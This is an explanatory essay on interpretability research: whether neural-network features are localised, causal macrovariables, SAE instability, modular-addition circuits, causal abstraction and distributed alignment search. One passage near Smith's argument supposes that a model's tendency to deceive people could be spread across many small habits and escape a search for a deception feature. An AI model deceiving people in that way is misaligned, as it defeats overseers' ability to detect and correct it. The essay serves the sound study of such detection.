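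The right-hand side is a function of the microstate (the full list of positions and velocities), just as a feature is a function of the activations. But it isn't linear. Reversing the velocity of every atom would change the sign of any weighted sum of the velocities but leave the temperature unchanged. A macroscopic variable therefore need not correspond to a direction, so this view of features is in one respect broader than the linear representation hypothesis.

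The thermodynamic definition is

1/T = dS/dE

Here E is the body's energy and S is its entropy, k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of microstates the body could be in at that energy. The volume and the number of atoms stay fixed. On this definition, a body is cold if a little extra energy greatly multiplies its number of possible microstates. When a hot body touches a cold one, heat flows to the cold body because it gains more entropy from the energy than the hot body loses. The flow stops when dS/dE is the same for both.

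The two definitions agree for a gas of N single atoms. In such a gas, Ω is proportional to E raised to the power 3N/2, so

S = (3/2)Nk ln E + constant

1/T = (3/2)Nk / E

The second line rearranges to E/N = (3/2)kT, which is the kinetic definition, since E/N is the mean energy per atom.

One can calculate mean kinetic energy from a single microstate, but thermodynamic temperature is defined through entropy, which depends on the number of microstates. Thermodynamic temperature therefore belongs to a *macrostate*, which consists of all the microstates that share an energy, a volume and a number of atoms. A feature computed from one activation vector is like mean kinetic energy. To define a thermodynamic temperature for a network, researchers would also have to decide which other activation vectors belong to the same macrostate and how to count them.

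### What makes temperature usable

Temperature is an unusually useful average, partly because a gas has so many atoms. In a group of N atoms within a larger gas, random collisions make the mean kinetic energy fluctuate by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)). For 100 atoms this is 8%. For the 2.4 × 10²² atoms in a litre of helium at ordinary pressure, it is about five parts in a trillion, and removing any one atom makes no measurable difference. The large number of atoms wouldn't help if a few of them had most of the energy. Similarly, one neuron can dominate an average over a thousand neurons if its activation is much larger than the rest.

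The gas also has to be at equilibrium, so that collisions have had time to spread the energy around. The temperature then determines the whole distribution of speeds, including the fraction of atoms that move at more than twice the average speed. If instead half the atoms are on the left of a container at 200 kelvin and half are on the right at 400 kelvin, the mean energy corresponds to 300 kelvin, but neither side is at that temperature. The mean also isn't enough to predict that heat will flow from right to left.

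Temperature also obeys laws that involve only macroscopic quantities, so using them requires no information about particular molecules. The pressure of a gas can be calculated from its temperature, volume and number of atoms, and mixing equal amounts of water at 20 and 60 degrees gives water at about 40 degrees. The average of all the ones and zeros in a computer's memory is also an average over billions of parts, but it is almost useless for predicting its own value a second later, because the program's next step depends on which digits are where. If a network's features obeyed laws like those for temperature, a researcher could calculate the features of layer 10 from the features of layer 5 without going back to the activations.

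Finally, a given temperature has the same effects whichever microstate produces it. In Chalupka's example, touching water at a certain temperature causes about the same pain whatever its molecules are doing, provided that the person and the other circumstances are the same. This condition matters most for interpretability because researchers can test it directly by setting a feature to the same value in several ways and comparing the outputs.

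### The same effect from every microstate

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, turned the last condition into a definition. Suppose a detailed state i, such as an image, influences another detailed state j, such as a recording of many neurons. Write man(i) for setting the first state to i by hand while leaving everything else alone. Two states i₁ and i₂ belong to the same causal class if

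P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every j

The *causal macrovariable* is the label of the class. To set it to some value, an experimenter chooses any detailed state in the corresponding class. By definition, which state they choose makes no difference to the result. The formula refers to states that have been set, not merely observed, because a state can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, a barometer's needle predicts the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

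They tried this on a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a regular rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half didn't respond to the image but sometimes produced a strong rhythm of their own. Given 10,000 images and the neurons' responses, the method recovered the right classes of image: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither. It filtered out the other half's rhythm because that rhythm didn't depend on the image. A method that grouped the recordings by similarity would have treated the rhythm as an important distinction. An SAE carries a similar risk because its training doesn't take the language model's output into account.

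A standard example of a variable that fails the condition comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. In their example, which uses invented numbers, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. They then change the numbers so that only the total matters:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk when the kinds matter | Risk when only the total matters |
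|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the kinds of cholesterol matter, the effect of bringing someone's total cholesterol to "medium" depends on how one does it. The person's risk could be 10% or 80%, compared with an average of 48% in the population Spirtes and Scheines describe. They call this an *ambiguous manipulation*. A randomised trial of one drug wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would produce a definite figure for that drug without showing that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on the heart. When only the total matters, there is no ambiguity because the risk is 30% either way.

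Even then, total cholesterol is a good variable only for predicting heart disease. Changing it still has an ambiguous effect on the example's other disease, which depends on HDL alone. Whether a quantity is a usable macroscopic variable therefore depends on which effects one is studying.

The two-neuron layer shows how this applies to features. A later unit that reads h₁ + h₂ responds identically to (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3), so the sum passes the test for that unit. A unit that multiplies the two activations computes 3, 4 and 3 for those states, so the sum fails. The state (4,0) also sums to 4, but its product is 0. An experimenter who set the sum to 4 and measured the second unit would get a result that depended on which pair of activations they used, as with cholesterol.

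If the layer feeds both units, the right variable has to preserve both the sum and the product. It must distinguish (2,2) from (3,1), but it can still treat (3,1) and (1,3) as the same, because pairs of numbers with the same sum and product can differ only in their order. The variable is still many-to-one, though it discards less than the sum did. If a third unit reads h₁ − h₂, the variable has to distinguish all three states, which requires the complete state of the layer. Chalupka and colleagues accept that macroscopic causes may sometimes be barely simpler than the detailed states beneath them. They regard whether a system has useful macroscopic causes as an empirical question that researchers can't settle by choosing a definition.

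A later unit can be nonlinear without making the sum unusable as a variable. If the second unit responds only to whether the product is above 2, it responds the same way to (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3), and differently only to states such as (4,0). The sum would then be a good variable for a network that never reached those states. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks avoid such states and meet the other conditions.

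Steering raises the same issue. Adding a reading vector is only one of many ways to increase a feature's value. If later layers depend only on the feature, all of these ways will have the same effect. If later layers also depend on something else that the vector changes, the experiment correctly measures the effect of adding that vector but is misleading about the effect of the feature. This could be why steering works for some inputs and backfires for others, although a poorly estimated direction could produce the same pattern.

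### Spread-out features and localised causes

Even a feature that meets all these conditions could have a localised cause. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, point out that pixels make up the features of an image rather than causing them, as atoms make up a table. In the same sense, the molecules in a bath make up its temperature, but the cause of that temperature is the boiler that heated the water, which has a definite location. Similarly, one attention head in layer 9 could set the value of a feature that is a sum over a thousand activations in layer 10. Evidence that a feature is spread across a layer counts against identifying it with a few neurons in that layer, but it doesn't rule out that a small set of earlier components computes it.

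Macroscopic quantities can also be parts of a larger mechanism. Höltgen (2021), in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, notes that temperature is macroscopic relative to molecules but microscopic in a climate model that uses hundreds of temperature measurements. Features could likewise summarise many neurons and still connect to one another in a circuit. Someone who thinks features are macroscopic therefore only has to reject circuits whose parts are individual neurons or heads.

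Some participants in online discussions of interpretability take a more radical position. One argues that it would be perverse to explain a king by his molecules. To understand what a king is, one has to look at the conflicts between farmers and bandits that gave kings a role, and each molecule carries hardly any information about that role. A language model learns about kings from text, which contains only scattered fragments, or "shards", of the larger phenomenon. Each fragment leaves a small imprint on the network during training, and there is no reason to expect the imprints to collect in one place among the weights or activations. The model's knowledge of kings would then depend on very many separate imprints acting together. The participant concludes that studying weights and activations is a poor way to understand the model, and that studying how the training data influence it is in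 principle more relevant.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the imprints being spread out. The kinetic energy of a gas is spread over every atom, yet a thermometer easily measures the gas's temperature. The imprints may also collect in activation space, since training can favour a single shared feature when several later computations use the same fact.

Another reply is that "one spot" is unclear. The critics agree that a concept needn't be confined to particular entries in the weight matrices. But there may be another way to write the same weights that separates the steps of the network's algorithm, even if it doesn't line up with neurons, heads or layers. In the two-neuron layer, the feature h₁ + h₂ involves both neurons, but in the coordinates s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, it is just s. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly traced previous-token attention in a real model to a pair of subcomponents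 that extended across several heads.

Finding a coordinate system that gives a feature its own coordinate doesn't show that the feature is localised, because the same can be done for temperature. We can represent the velocities of N helium atoms as a single point in a space of 3N dimensions. The mean kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the point's distance from the origin, so in coordinates made up of a distance and a set of angles, the distance alone determines the temperature. Yet the temperature isn't in any particular part of the gas. A new description of a network's weights is more informative if the same coordinates separate many features at once and make the computations between them simple.

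## The view that features depend on how the network is described

Two sets of coordinates can describe the same activations equally well and still give different lists of features. On the third view, this is normal because a network has no single list of features, and what researchers find depends partly on the description they choose. If this view is right, a claim that a feature is localised is incomplete without the description the feature belongs to.

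### Three uses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. When asked for a definition, they usually say features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the variables that a correct decompilation would recover. Olah's comparison with a compiled program relies on this definition. It assumes the network implements one clean algorithm and that people could find and understand it, and either assumption could be false.

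In practice, researchers tend to call a noticeable property of the input a feature if the network represents it and changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. For example, a direction for French counts as a feature if adding it makes a model write French. Theoretical work often takes features as given. Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks because they had supplied the feature values as input.

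The different meanings of "feature" are easy to confuse. If adding a direction makes a model write French, the direction is a feature in the practical sense. But the model's algorithm might have no variable for French, only separate variables for accents, articles and word endings that usually change together. One researcher who worked on the modular addition networks described below knows of no definite computational primitives outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

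### Red and blue eggs and cubes

The same researcher gives an example in which a model looks at a picture of an object and has to say whether it is a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. Suppose that one layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer uses them to choose the answer. Let R be the direction for red, so that −R stands for blue, and let S be the direction for egg, so that −S stands for cube. The activation vectors are then roughly:

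- red egg: R + S
- red cube: R − S
- blue egg: −R + S
- blue cube: −R − S

One can describe this layer as having two features, colour and shape, or as having four, one for each kind of object, with exactly one active at a time. If a researcher has tested the model on twenty pictures, a list of twenty features, one per picture, also describes everything the researcher has seen.

These descriptions range from memorised cases, through case analysis, to computational primitives. Colour and shape are the natural candidates for primitives, especially if someone wrote the weights by hand with those two variables in mind. But the four object features are useful too. Software testers often divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and test one example from each. Similarly, if a model's activations differ between the four kinds of object but are similar within each kind, a researcher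 can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Memorised cases are sometimes the right description as well. For example, no rule predicts celebrities' birthdays, so a model that gives them correctly has probably memorised each one.

An SAE trained on this layer wouldn't necessarily find colour and shape. Its coefficients can't be negative, so it would need four directions for the properties (red, blue, egg and cube), as many as for the objects. If R and S are perpendicular and have length 1, the SAE can reconstruct a red egg exactly from "red" and "egg" with coefficients of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. It can also do so from a single "red egg" direction with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the sum of the coefficients, so it would favour the four object directions. With a large enough dictionary, the SAE could give each picture its own direction, which would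 also capture how that picture differs from others of the same kind.

### Three explanations of modular addition

We know how the layer in the eggs-and-cubes example works because we made it up, but researchers have to infer how a trained network works. They have explained one kind of small network, which learns modular addition, in three different ways. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, because the count returns to 0 at 59.

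Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on this task in 2023. They found that it represents each number a by the sine and cosine of ka, for a few values of k, which turns numbers into angles around a circle. For each k, it gives a candidate answer c a score of roughly

cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. To obtain the angle for a + b, the network needs products, because

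cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

Nanda and colleagues ran the MLP block on every possible input and found that multiplication described its output well. They didn't explain how the block multiplies, which is puzzling because it can only take weighted sums and set negative numbers to zero. One of the researchers later suggested, after studying other toy networks, that it uses the identity

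xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximates each square with straight line segments.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, reached a third explanation. They studied a variant in which the attention heads simply average the vectors for the two numbers. This produces the angle k(a + b)/2, and the MLP block has to double it. They found that the block does so by approximating an integral:

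∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. This explains why the angle associated with a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle associated with its input weights. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency k in its input and output, and in 78 of those 100 the doubling also held closely at every main frequency.

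All three explanations describe the inputs and outputs of the MLP block in much the same way, as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The description of the variables inside the block changed from products to squares to rectangles under a curve. A researcher trying to find where the network computes the square of x + y would have been looking for a computation that, on the latest explanation, the network doesn't perform.

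### Dictionaries of different sizes

SAEs allow a more direct test, because researchers can train several on the same activations and compare them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. They inserted directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activations more accurately.

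Some insertions improved the copy, which means the smaller SAE had missed some information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing close to it. Other insertions made the copy worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was now counted twice.

The larger dictionaries were more complete, but their directions weren't always more basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to break each one into simpler directions. The direction for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They explain such compound directions with an example much like the eggs and cubes, in which a large enough SAE gives every combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square",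 its own direction.

The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions it was trained on, so Einstein's direction may contain something the simpler directions miss. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the hope that a large enough dictionary would give a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

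### Dictionaries from different random seeds

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary, ignoring the order and sign of the directions. If runs disagree, they can't all have found the network's own features, though agreement wouldn't prove that they had.

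Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 directions each on an MLP block of the small language model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the directions of one SAE with those of the other to maximise the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the directions were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 directions, 30% were shared. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the directions in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the others.

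Some of the unshared directions had clear meanings. For example, one SAE had a direction for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first direction existed.

Later work makes this look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable directions did much more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Together, however, they covered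 roughly the same subspace in each run, so the SAEs seem to have learned different axes for the same region of activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Their SAEs reliably recovered the 80 directions that were spread across the space. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the SAEs rarely recovered them individually, although the plane itself was a stable feature of the data. If a network uses a region in this way, researchers may be able to locate it even though no direction within it is special.

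The most influential directions can be an exception to this pattern. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked directions by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 typically failed to reappear with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put nearly all the variation in a layer along one direction.

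An SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. For example, it can represent the vector (10, 0) directly or as the sum of (5, 3) and (5, −3), whose vertical parts cancel. Removing only one of the pair leaves an error of 3 in the vertical direction, so each looks important although neither has a role of its own. Many recent SAEs limit how many directions can be active but not how large their coefficients are, so their training doesn't favour the single vector. A penalty on the coefficients does favour it, because the pair has a total length of about 11.7 instead of 10. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 6% to 95%.

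The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are compatible with this, since the troublesome directions make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Removing the dominant direction before training also largely fixed the problem at the top of the ranking, but only 44 to 68% of directions across the whole dictionary were then shared between seeds. Some of the dependence on the seed is therefore an avoidable side effect of the method, but much of it remains. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable a dictionary is across seeds as well as how accurately it reconstructs the activations.

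### The strong feature hypothesis

These experiments don't rule out that a true list of features exists and SAEs are just bad at finding it. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that there may be no such list. He accepts that networks represent some things as directions, but he doubts the *strong feature hypothesis*, which says that a network's whole computation consists of interacting directions, each with one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the network, and researchers could check the list for anything dangerous.

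Smith's simplest counterexample is a variable that counts how many times a program has gone through a loop. The variable has a definite function, and a network could devote a direction to something similar. But it needn't correspond to anything in the input or output, and it makes sense only to someone who knows which loop it counts. Researchers usually interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they would learn little about a counter this way. The example is a problem for the idea that each feature has a meaning in isolation, but not for localisation, because a direction that held the count would have a location even if nobody could say what it was for.

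His other main argument, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, does threaten localisation. A system can behave as though it knows something without storing that knowledge in any particular place. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched through many continuations and the first move came out better on average. The program must record its choice somewhere, but it may have no part that represents the reason. Explicit representations also can't produce behaviour on their own. If a player consults a mental picture of the board, some process still has to work out the legal moves from it, and if that process consulted another picture, that picture would need interpreting too.

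AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs alongside its neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example shows that knowledge can exist without a location, but it doesn't show that this is common in language models. Still, if a model's tendency to deceive people came from many small habits, as a bacterium's pursuit of reproduction does, a search for a deception feature could miss it.

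Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, makes a different objection, that features may not form a dictionary for the activations even if every feature is a single number that a later part of the network can read along a direction. His example is a model with directions for a thousand animals, all within a space whose fifty dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The vector for an elephant is a combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read furriness, for example to predict that someone with allergies will sneeze.

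The model therefore uses all 1,050 features, but an SAE's sum can't include them all at their proper values. The elephant feature alone accounts for the whole vector, and so do the attributes together, so including both doubles the vector's length. Halving every coefficient corrects the length, but the coefficients then no longer match the values that the circuits read. If researchers use only the animals, the allergy circuit appears to have up to a thousand separate inputs, and if they use only the attributes, the circuit for facts about elephants appears to have fifty.

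One critic replied that the attributes are the real features, since the model can't represent an elephant without giving it the attributes of an elephant. Bushnaq answered that some circuits still depend on the elephant direction in particular, and that describing them in terms of attributes would make them very hard to recognise. He concludes that researchers should split up the computation first and then see which directions each part reads. On this account, the network has a definite set of features, which depend on the description only in that no single dictionary can display all of them at once.

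### Whether this makes features arbitrary

Claims about features can be wrong even if features depend on how the network is described. Two descriptions that fit the same observations can make different predictions about new inputs and interventions, so choosing a description to suit a claim is not enough to make the claim true.

Suppose a researcher takes the activation vector for a red egg, subtracts the one for a blue egg, and adds the result to the vector for a blue cube. If the layer represents colour and shape separately, the calculation is

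(R + S) − (−R + S) + (−R − S) = R − S

and the model should answer "red cube". If the layer instead has four unrelated directions, one per kind of object, the result is a mixture of three objects, none of them a red cube, and there is no reason to expect that answer. The list of twenty pictures makes no prediction about this experiment, or about a twenty-first picture. If the model does answer "red cube", the researcher can still use the four object features for testing, but will have learned that they aren't independent of one another.

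The explanations of modular addition differ in a similar way. A table of the MLP block's output for all 3,481 pairs of numbers is accurate, but it doesn't explain what individual neurons contribute. The integral does, so it can be used to predict the effect of removing a few of them. Yip and colleagues also used it to calculate an upper limit on the block's error from the weights, without running the block on every pair. The limit was 48% to 70% of the size of the correct result, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% is evidence that the integral captures something real about the weights, and the gap between the limit and the actual error indicates how much it leaves unexplained.

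Some findings might also hold when the description changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that, in networks trained to solve equations from physics, SAEs with different seeds found quite different directions in the same network (average cosine similarity of about 0.35), but a measure of causal localisation was stable across networks. The paper concludes that this localisation belongs to the networks' representations and not to any particular SAE. That is plausible, but the paper varied the SAE's seed when comparing directions and the network's seed when comparing localisation. A more direct test would keep the network fixed and calculate the localisation measure with each SAE.

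A feature's location is meaningful only once the description of the network is specified, even if that description is a good one. In the layer with eggs and cubes, red has a single direction if the features are colour and shape. If the features are the four objects, red has no feature of its own, but is part of two of them. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether red is localised while agreeing about every activation in the layer and the result of every experiment on it.

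## Which functions of the activations may count as features

In the layer with eggs and cubes, both lists of features were simple functions of the activations, but a function can also be a table that lists every activation vector the layer can produce, with a value for each. If different inputs always produce different activation vectors, such a table can record any property of the input. A layer that keeps all the information in a sentence would then have a feature for whether the sentence's number of letters is prime.

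Few researchers would accept this as a feature, because the network does not use it. Causal abstraction is an attempt to define this kind of use precisely.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a function τ translates states of the network into values of these variables. The translation is usually many-to-one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the term *fiber* for the set of all network states that translate into the same value of a variable, such as the states of the two-neuron layer whose activations add up to 4.

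For a network N and an algorithm A, the requirement is

τ(N with I set to i, run on x) = A with τ(I = i), run on τ(x)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. A macroscopic variable must have the same effect whichever microstate produces it, and this requirement extends that condition from a single variable to a whole algorithm.

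Researchers test the requirement with *interchange interventions*, a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the outcome. They run the network on one input, the base, but set part of its activations to the values they would have on another input, the source. They then make the same substitution in the corresponding variable of the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

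Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two neurons have the activations

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm copies p into one variable and q into another, then combines them.

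Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ carries p. With "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source, the algorithm takes p from the source and answers "true". The network takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false". This is the only disagreement among the 16 possible pairs, so the guess scores 94% despite being wrong. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs.

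Rotating the activations by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If the researcher swaps y₁ instead of h₁, the network and the algorithm agree in all 16 cases. The layer did contain p, but in a direction that involves both neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, researchers don't know the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

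1. The researcher proposes an algorithm and chooses one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable to occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher calculates what the algorithm would output if the variable took its value from the source.
3. A matrix R rotates the activation vectors of both inputs. The first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector are replaced with the source's, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back.
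4. The rest of the network runs on the altered activations and produces an output.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found these variables in the first layer with 100% accuracy, whereas no alignment with whole neurons did better than 73%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. DAS therefore looks like it successfully localised the two variables to the first layer.

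Their other experiment shows that even a perfect score can leave unclear what a variable represents. They used BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with 100% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation within that variable's dimensions, which split almost perfectly into one representation for each word. The layer therefore seems to have stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Copying both words also copies the relation, so the original test couldn't distinguish the two possibilities. The equality variables didn't split in this way.

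The relation between the words is a many-to-one function of BERT's activations, and intervening on it has the same effect as in the algorithm. But the network presumably computes the relation in a later layer, so the experiment found only a place where the relation could be read.

### Why any algorithm will fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation is replaced with an arbitrary invertible function. They call such a function an *alignment map*. It has to be invertible because the experimenter must turn the altered coordinates back into activations before running the rest of the network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

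- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them, as one could number all possible texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Later layers can produce any output if they receive suitable activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
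- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a perfect alignment with the network, so the test can't rule out any account of how the network reaches its answers. The algorithm and the network still have to give the same answers when nobody intervenes, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network which sorts objects by colour also sorts them by shape.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly produce different activations for different inputs. The assumption about outputs can fail, since some language models can't predict certain tokens whatever their activations, but this seems to be rare.

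A case with four inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube, and outputs the object's colour by passing it along. Another algorithm gives the same answers but first computes whether the object is "matched", meaning a red egg or a blue cube. It then outputs "red" for a matched egg or an unmatched cube, and "blue" otherwise.

| Object | Code | Matched? | Answer |
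|---|---|---|---|
| red egg | 1 | yes | red |
| red cube | 2 | no | red |
| blue egg | 3 | no | blue |
| blue cube | 4 | yes | blue |

"Matched" is easy to read from the layer. The four objects produce four different activation vectors, so a map can assign each vector a code and use the table to convert that code into the answer. The map identifies the object and then does the rest of the calculation itself.

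The intervention requirement is supposed to rule this out. If the base is a red cube and the source is a red egg, the algorithm takes "matched" from the egg and the shape from the cube, and outputs "blue" although both objects are red. It seems that a network that only passes the colour along would not output "blue".

But the map also determines what the intervention does to the activations. Suppose the map repeats each object's code, so that a red egg becomes (1,1) and a red cube becomes (2,2). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1,2), which no object produces. The experimenter has to turn (1,2) back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. One can therefore choose a map that sends (1,2) to activations for which the later layers answer "blue", such as some very close to those for a blue cube. The same can be done for each of the twelve mixed codes, using activations that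 lead to the algorithm's answer. Every intervention then agrees with the algorithm, but only because the algorithm's answers were built into the map.

The argument still works with infinitely many texts, because the mixed codes are countable, while the activations that lead to any given answer fill a continuous region with uncountably many points. Another code can therefore always be chosen from that region.

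Requiring interventions on a feature to match the algorithm is a stricter test than requiring only that the feature can be read from the activations. It excludes a feature in a layer that the rest of the network ignores, because no change to that layer could produce the algorithm's answers. But if any map from activations to features is allowed, the test excludes little else. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss features that the network stores in other ways, but without that restriction they have no principled way to decide how complex a map a given accuracy justifies.

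### Flexible maps and random weights

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it depends on perfect information about the network and its activations. They therefore also tried trainable maps built from reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be calculated from their outputs.

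On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave the same pattern Geiger and colleagues had found, with much lower accuracy in the third layer. When a ten-layer reversible network replaced the rotations, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The equality variables had seemed to be in the first layer only because the search was limited to rotations.

The flexible maps also worked on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. The most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, even in the trained network, no map did much better than guessing for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable. Further experiments suggested that the layer contained this information but that the reversible network was too small to extract it.

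Sutter and colleagues then turned to the task in which a language model has to work out who received an object. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave it to", or ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John gave it to". They used models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the models had random weights, flexible maps aligned the algorithm with every size of model at 100% accuracy. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them, although less accurately than before training.

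The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, so its accuracy did not show when the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

A perfect score from the eight-layer map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the variable. The simplest successful map became less complex with training, which is more informative because it suggests that learning the task made the variable easier to extract. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

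### Readable features in random transformers

Finding features with an SAE doesn't require a proposed algorithm, so nobody can fit the features to a favourite hypothesis in this way. But the usual scores for SAE features also do not reliably distinguish a trained network from a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

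To score a feature, a language model described it from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other examples had activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar, particularly for the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control experiment that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

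Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network could preserve this pattern. It scrambles the vector for "serendipitous" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn an easily described direction for the word even though the network was never trained.

In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to one token or a few. The scores therefore measured whether a feature had a clear description, but missed much of what training had added. The gap in scores between trained and random models was larger in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

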